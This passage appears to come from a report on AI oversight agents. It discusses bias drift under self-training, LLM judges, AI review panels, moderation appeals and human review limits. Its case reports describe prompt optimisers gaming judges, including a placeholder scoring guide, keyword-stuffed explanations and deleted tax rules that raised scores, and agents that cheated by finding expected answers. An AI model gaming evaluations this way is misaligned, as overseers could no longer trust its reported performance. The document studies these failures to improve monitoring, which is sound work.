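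Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, give a reason for caution about restarting. They repeatedly trained a very small model on biographies it had written, then measured how differently it recognised the professions of men and women. This bias score started at 13.2. When the model completed the openings of real biographies, the score reached 19.4 after five rounds of continued training and 17.9 with restarts. When it wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the score ended at 13.5 with continued training and 18.9 with restarts.

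The paper concludes that continued training is worse, but in the second comparison the continued model had the lower bias score. That score may partly reflect a loss of ability, because by then the model scored 24.6% on a general test where guessing gives 25%. In either case, restarting did not prevent the bias from growing.

### What could explain the difference

The experiments differ in how they trained the models and where each round began.

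| Experiment | Restarted each round | Continued from the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, political lean | Not tested | Grew |
| Imitation, gender bias | Grew | Grew in one set-up, rose and fell back in the other |
| Imitation, implanted traits | Mostly steady or fading | Not part of the main tests |
| Preference training, implanted traits | Mostly steady or fading | Often grew |

Roe and colleagues attribute their results to the direction of training. Imitation tends to weaken a trait because each model usually copies the previous one imperfectly. Their preference training instead rewarded the model for being more like its predecessor and less like the original, which pushed the trait in the same direction in every cycle.

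DPO penalizes a model for moving away from a reference model, but the penalty did not stop the drift because the researchers used the latest model as the reference in each cycle. If the penalty allowed a trait to grow by five points per cycle, ten cycles could add 50 points. Restarting each cycle from the original model would limit the total to about five.

In this experiment, the latest model's answer always won, so no judge chose between answers. An oversight agent trained on its own preferences might drift less if its errors were only random, because they would not push it in a consistent direction. But the meta-judge that preferred the higher score 98% of the time nearly followed a fixed rule.

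The source of the bias probably matters too. Roe and colleagues added traits the original model lacked, so every restart removed them from the weights. Proskurina and colleagues restarted from a model that already had a gender bias, so each restart brought it back. The two studies also define growth differently, and requiring growth of 15 points would miss a slow drift.

An oversight agent's developers could therefore keep the original weights and retrain from them each time, using all the labelled cases collected so far. This should limit biases that the agent acquires through training, but not those it had from the start, such as a tendency to misread one kind of database command.

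Restarting also does not remove any bias in the cases themselves. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues describe how a model that serves one group of users badly may receive fewer queries from that group, and so less data for its next round of training. Similarly, a coding agent might stop requesting commands that the overseer always blocks. The overseer would then have few new examples to show it that those commands were harmless, whichever weights it started from.

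## Reports from systems in use

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the bias in advance or knew the right answers. Companies that let models rewrite instructions during ordinary work run into failures nobody planned, and their engineers sometimes publish case reports. A single careful report can prove that a failure happens, and the logs often show how. It cannot show how often, because engineers write only about the failures they noticed. It is also weak evidence about causes, because working teams tend to change several things at once and have no comparison group.

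### A broken judge with a better score

The most detailed report of this kind is Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026). Over several months, Wahi ran loops in which one language model rewrote another's instructions to raise the second model's score. Nine of the ten sets of test cases came from contract and compliance review, and the tenth was 54 directories of software that a judge rated for quality. Some loops rewrote the instructions of the agent doing the work, and others rewrote the judge's.

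In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the software that read the ratings silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error against the reference scores fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, and the loop adopted the placeholder as its best version of the guide.

This could happen because the original judge was too generous. For example, if experts score four directories 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 4, 4, 4 and 5, the judge is off by 1.25 points on average. A program that always gives a 3 is off by half a point on average, even though it scores the best and worst code the same. Wahi writes in one place that only a human audit caught the fault, but elsewhere counts it among the rejections by automatic checks, so it is unclear which safeguard caught it.

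An oversight agent could fail the same way if its software treated an unreadable verdict as an approval. When 98% of actions are harmless, an agent that produced only unreadable verdicts would approve every action and score 98% accuracy. The stricter version of the month's agent scored lower, at about 97%, even though it caught 90% of dangerous actions.

In another case the labels were wrong. Contract reviewers had marked clauses and written comments, and a program converted their work into labels. The program labelled a clause compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing from the record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge relied on the label and counted the flag as a false alarm. The optimiser then removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions,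 which raised the agent's score but made its work worse.

Many oversight records probably have a similar default. If a company treats every action without an incident report as harmless, an agent that rightly blocks harmful but unreported actions in a test will appear to raise false alarms. An optimiser would then loosen the instructions that led to the correct blocks.

The optimiser also found a weakness in one judge without being directed to it. The judge compared the agent's written reasons with a human reviewer's and gave too much credit for certain keywords. The optimiser told the agent to open every explanation with a set passage full of those keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

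### Six rounds of calibration

The judge of software quality tended to miss serious faults in tidy code. One program reserved memory in a fast loop and never released it, which would eventually crash it. The judge rated its robustness 4 out of 5, while a human expert rated it 1. Another program contained working passwords and discarded every error message, but the judge praised its error handling as defensive.

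Wahi tried to correct this leniency in six rounds. The table gives the share of the 54 directories where the judge's score exactly matched the reference score, and the number of directories calculated from that share.

| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Directories matched | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original instructions | 46.3% | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% | 24 | 0.69 |
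| 3 | Maximum score for code with memory leaks | 46.3% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checking | 44.4% | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum score for a second kind of leak | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

The last change reversed the order of the output without rewording the scoring guide. A language model writes from left to right, so a judge that gives its score first may then produce reasons to fit it. Wahi concludes that rewording a judge's instructions has little effect, while constraining its output works because the judge cannot ignore the constraint.

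The counts support this only weakly. The number of matching directories varied by at most two across the first five rounds, and the sixth round matched five more than the fifth and three more than the first. Even if the new order corrected five scores and introduced no new errors, a result that extreme would occur by chance about 6% of the time under an exact McNemar's test. The fall in average error is more encouraging, and the result fits the earlier finding that judges changed fewer verdicts when they wrote down their evidence first.

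Rewording rules has worked elsewhere. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) studied judges that check an answer against a list of rules. When Claude Haiku 5.5 checked a chatbot's advice to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep against a single rule on regulated advice, it found a violation, but it found none when the same rule was part of a long list. Judges were nearly always more lenient with the list than with the single rule, and in every model tested the problem grew as the list got longer. Clearer rules and further training both made judges more consistent, but prompts for structured reasoning did not reliably help.

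This is a particular risk for an agent that adds a rule to its instructions after each mistake. As the list grows, the agent may begin to overlook violations of rules it used to apply correctly. Its developers would need to retest the old rules after each addition.

Wahi had also tuned the judge on 15 of the directories, where it reached 80% agreement (12 of 15). With the same instructions, it reached only 51.9% on all 54. If the 15 are part of the 54, as the description of the data suggests, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%). Hu and Tang found that small selection sets overstate gains, but the drop may also come from a difference in scoring. Senior engineers had scored the 15 directories by hand, while a model tuned to imitate them had scored the other 39. Wahi admits that this treats a model's opinion as the right answer, which the paper itself argues against.

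### Fixed checks that outrank the model

After these failures, Wahi divided the work so that no model could both propose a change and apply it. The resulting system handles a proposed change to an agent's instructions as follows:

1. One model studies the failed cases and explains what went wrong.
2. A second model drafts a small change to the instructions.
3. A program runs fixed checks. It rejects drafts with too many edits or examples, drafts that tell the agent to open files or run commands, and drafts that break the output format.
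4. A third model grades any draft that passes, mainly on whether it states a general rule or just memorises a test case.
5. The program applies the change, runs the test cases again and undoes the change if fewer of them pass.

A rejection in step 3 is final, even if the grading model would have approved the draft. If a set of cases is large enough, the program also hides some of them from all three models and records only the total pass rate on those. Some evaluated agents had cheated by finding the expected answers, so Wahi now includes a case that no honest agent can pass, and a perfect score triggers an investigation.

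In roughly fifty rounds of revision, the system rejected or undid 13 changes. Six of the 13 had passed the fixed checks and been approved by the grading model, but then made results worse. One of them lowered a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The grading model could read a change but not predict how the agent would behave with it, so only the repeated test revealed the damage. In the largest run, the tests used about 45 million tokens (short pieces of text), compared with about 15,000 for the three models.

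The repeated test also depends on the labels. It would have favoured the change that deleted the tax rules, because that change raised the score. A fixed check could have prevented the deletion only if someone had already listed the tax rules as protected text.

Wahi reports other weaknesses in the design. The drafting model's guidance allowed three new examples per change, but the fixed checks allowed only one, and this mismatch caused two of the 13 rejections. The drafting model also gets up to three attempts and retains the grader's objections between them, so an accepted third draft may be a better change or may only be more likely to pass the grader.

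The evidence that the whole system improves agents is thin. In the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain was only two cases, and repeating a test with no changes could shift the result by one case. Wahi argues that similar gains on training and held-out cases are unlikely to be a coincidence. Every model came from one family, most sets had fewer than 20 cases, and nobody outside the company can rerun the work.

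Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) describes a study in which Anja Surina and colleagues repeated part of *Hyperagents*, an earlier experiment with a program that rewrites its own code. They reproduced the advantage of self-modifying agents, but it shrank substantially once they told the comparison agent where to find its evaluation records. A more explicit objective brought the two approaches close together.

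### Panels of AI reviewers

Companies also try to use one model to catch another's mistakes. GitHub, which hosts software projects, now has several AI reviewers examine the same code change independently. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026), GitHub tested two leading models on 219 changes from open-source projects. At a budget of $3 per review, the two together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model arrangement, so using both reduced the number of missed bugs by only about an eighth.

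GitHub's cheapest tier uses four reviewers and publishes a comment only if enough of them report the same problem. This removes many false alarms but can also discard a real bug that only one reviewer noticed. If four independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of spotting a bug, there is a 76% chance that at least one will find it, but only a 35% chance that at least two will. An oversight panel that required two votes to block would miss many of the hard cases that at least one reviewer caught.

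The middle tier instead gives the findings to another reviewer that can open files outside the proposed change. In one case, a reviewer warned that an app might crash if a product was missing, but the extra reviewer had evidence from a separate file that the app already handled this. A vote among the original reviewers would not have supplied that evidence. GitHub tried the middle and cheapest tiers on 1.4 million proposed changes. It estimates that the middle tier catches 61% of issues at a median cost of $1.18 per review, and that the cheapest catches 57% at $0.19.

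In the largest study of shared blind spots, *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences, then compared the results with the original human reviews. Each model agreed with human reviewers about as closely as other humans did, so a developer who tested the models one at a time would have found little wrong.

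Together, the eight AI reviewers scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. They also left out between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

Newsroom America reports that after the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Nine models then acted as the final decision-maker. When they read AI reviews, all nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of submissions, compared with 5.8% when they read human reviews. In one example, all nine accepted a paper that the conference had rejected, although most of them rejected it when they saw the human reviews. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more varied panel and instructions that discouraged conformity. None both restored independent judgment and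 improved the panel's scores.

These were tests on old submissions, and no conference acted on the results. The study also treats human reviews as the standard, so its main count of missed weaknesses leaves out real problems that only the models noticed. Panels can score much higher against a more objective standard. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. Some of the human complaints in the larger study were probably matters of opinion, which may explain part of the difference.

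The seven errors that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An oversight panel might have the same trouble noticing that a coding agent never made a backup. A checklist of required steps could help, because the panel would then look for each step. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the systems may also have made many mistaken complaints while finding the other 93 errors.

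Models also differ widely in strictness. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. The most lenient model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and the strictest did so for all of them. When Hamroun planted a flaw in each article, the models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Some harsh reviews may be justified, since published articles can have real faults. But a model that recommends major changes to every paper doesn't help an editor choose between them. Replacing one overseer with another could also greatly change the threshold for blocking without anyone intending it.

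### What appeals reveal about moderation errors

Social media platforms have far more experience with automated blocking than AI companies do. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must publish reports on their automated moderation, with indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. The reports must also include how many complaints users made about the platforms' decisions and how many decisions the platforms reversed. The Act bars platforms from deciding these complaints by automated means alone, so a reversal involves some human judgment.

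Reversals are useful examples of mistakes, but the rate of reversal is a poor estimate of the error rate because users choose which decisions to appeal. Let $e$ be the share of removals that were wrong, $a_w$ the chance that a user appeals a wrong removal and $a_r$ the chance that a user appeals a right one. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, the share of appeals that succeed is

$$\frac{e\,a_w}{e\,a_w + (1-e)\,a_r}.$$

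Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts and 5,000 of the removals are wrong. If users appeal 20% of the wrong removals and 1% of the right ones, the platform will receive 1,000 justified appeals and 950 unjustified ones. About 51% of appeals will succeed, although only 5% of removals were wrong. Dividing the 1,000 reversals by all 100,000 removals gives 1%, a fifth of the true error rate. If the platform made appeals easier, both figures could change even if its moderation stayed the same.

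Appeals can also hide a bias between groups. If speakers of one language appeal 20% of wrong removals and speakers of another appeal 5%, equal error rates will produce four times as many reversals in the first language. A moderation system that learned from reversals would get most of its corrections from the people who appeal most. Similarly, an oversight agent would learn most from users who protest when it blocks their commands, and very little from those who give up and find another way.

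Most appeals concern content the platform removed. Users can also complain when a platform leaves up a post they reported, but harmful posts that nobody reported produce no appeals. A random audit of both removed and remaining posts avoids these problems because users don't influence which cases it includes.

### Google's audit method

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes its three parts. In the first, developers give the judge the same output several times and measure how much its scores vary. Large swings suggest that the scoring guide is ambiguous. But a judge can be almost perfectly consistent and still reject a quarter of correct answers, as the restaurant experiment showed.

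The second part compares the judge with human experts. Google warns that plain agreement is misleading when most test items are valid, because a lenient judge will look accurate while missing the errors. It recommends measures that correct for chance. A common one is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the verdicts had the same totals but no relation to the labels. The month's agent agreed with the labels on 98.6% of actions. An agent that blocked 258 actions at random would agree on about 95.5%, so kappa is 0.69. An agent that approved everything would have an accuracy of 98% and a kappa of zero. Kappa would also have exposed Wahi's broken judge, since a judge that always answers 3 scores zero.

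Kappa does not distinguish misses from false alarms. An agent with the same numbers of justified blocks and correct approvals, but 98 misses and 40 false alarms, would also score 0.69. If a miss is fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm, that agent would do more than twice as much harm. Developers still need to report the two error rates separately.

The third part uses several judges. Google suggests giving each judge a single criterion, such as accuracy or tone, so that polished writing does not raise the score for accuracy. Liao and colleagues found that judges applied a rule more strictly when they checked it alone, which supports this suggestion. Google also suggests running at least two different models on the same output and watching for disagreement. That can reveal that one judge has changed, but the eight models in Wei's panel together overlooked many weaknesses. Of the three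 parts, only the comparison with human experts brings in evidence from outside the models.

### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they enter the market or go into service. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and they must take suitable measures against any such feedback loop.

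The two-source example contains such a loop, in which the overseer's wrong blocks made it stricter with B. Article 15 does not prescribe a way to prevent this, but reviewing a random sample of blocked actions could reveal it.

Many oversight agents will probably fall outside the rule. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and school admissions, and an agent that only supervises a coding assistant is not clearly on it. It is also less clear whether an agent "continues to learn" when it rewrites its instructions or memory but its weights stay fixed, though the error can grow in the same way.

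Under the original Act, these duties would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, with final deadlines of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Limits of human review

Audits, appeals and Google's comparison with experts all depend on people, who also make mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on why these mistakes happen. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and users who get a stream of requests stop paying attention to what they approve. People also tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

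Practice does not necessarily improve oversight. As automation takes over a task, people lose the skill and the knowledge of the situation they would need to step in, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents also take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight can enter the training data. If users approve almost everything without reading it, and a company trains an AI overseer on those approvals, the overseer will learn to approve almost everything.

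Specialists working without an AI also miss many errors. In a 2008 experiment, 607 reviewers found 27% of the errors that researchers had planted in medical papers. *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, an article on the Polish technology site GeekWeek, reports that a team led by Ruslan Rust has given extended versions of this test to 15 language models. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, and the weakest model found more than half.

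The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human reviewers, who were not asked to list every error. Many may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper. But people often review this way, and an engineer who has found one good reason to block an action may not look for a second.

Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that Gary King and Steven Worthington at Harvard compared 134 paid human reviews with reviews by Claude. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI's review 87% of the time. GPT-5.5, acting as the judge, preferred it every time. Ten pairs is a small sample, and a preferred review is not necessarily more accurate. Still, the result gives developers little reason to assume that a human label is better just because a person wrote it.

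Errors by human reviewers also distort an audit. Suppose tired reviewers examine all the month's actions. They confirm the 160 dangerous ones that the agent blocked, but recognise only half of the 40 it missed. They will count 180 dangerous actions and 20 misses, and report a miss rate of 11% when the true rate is 20%.

Developers can reduce the problem by asking for fewer and better labels. A reviewer who sees 50 randomly chosen cases a week, without the agent's verdict or reasons, has more time for each one and can't simply agree with the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to notice their fatigue. Adding actions with known answers to the queue, as suggested earlier for shared bias, would let developers estimate the reviewers' miss rate.
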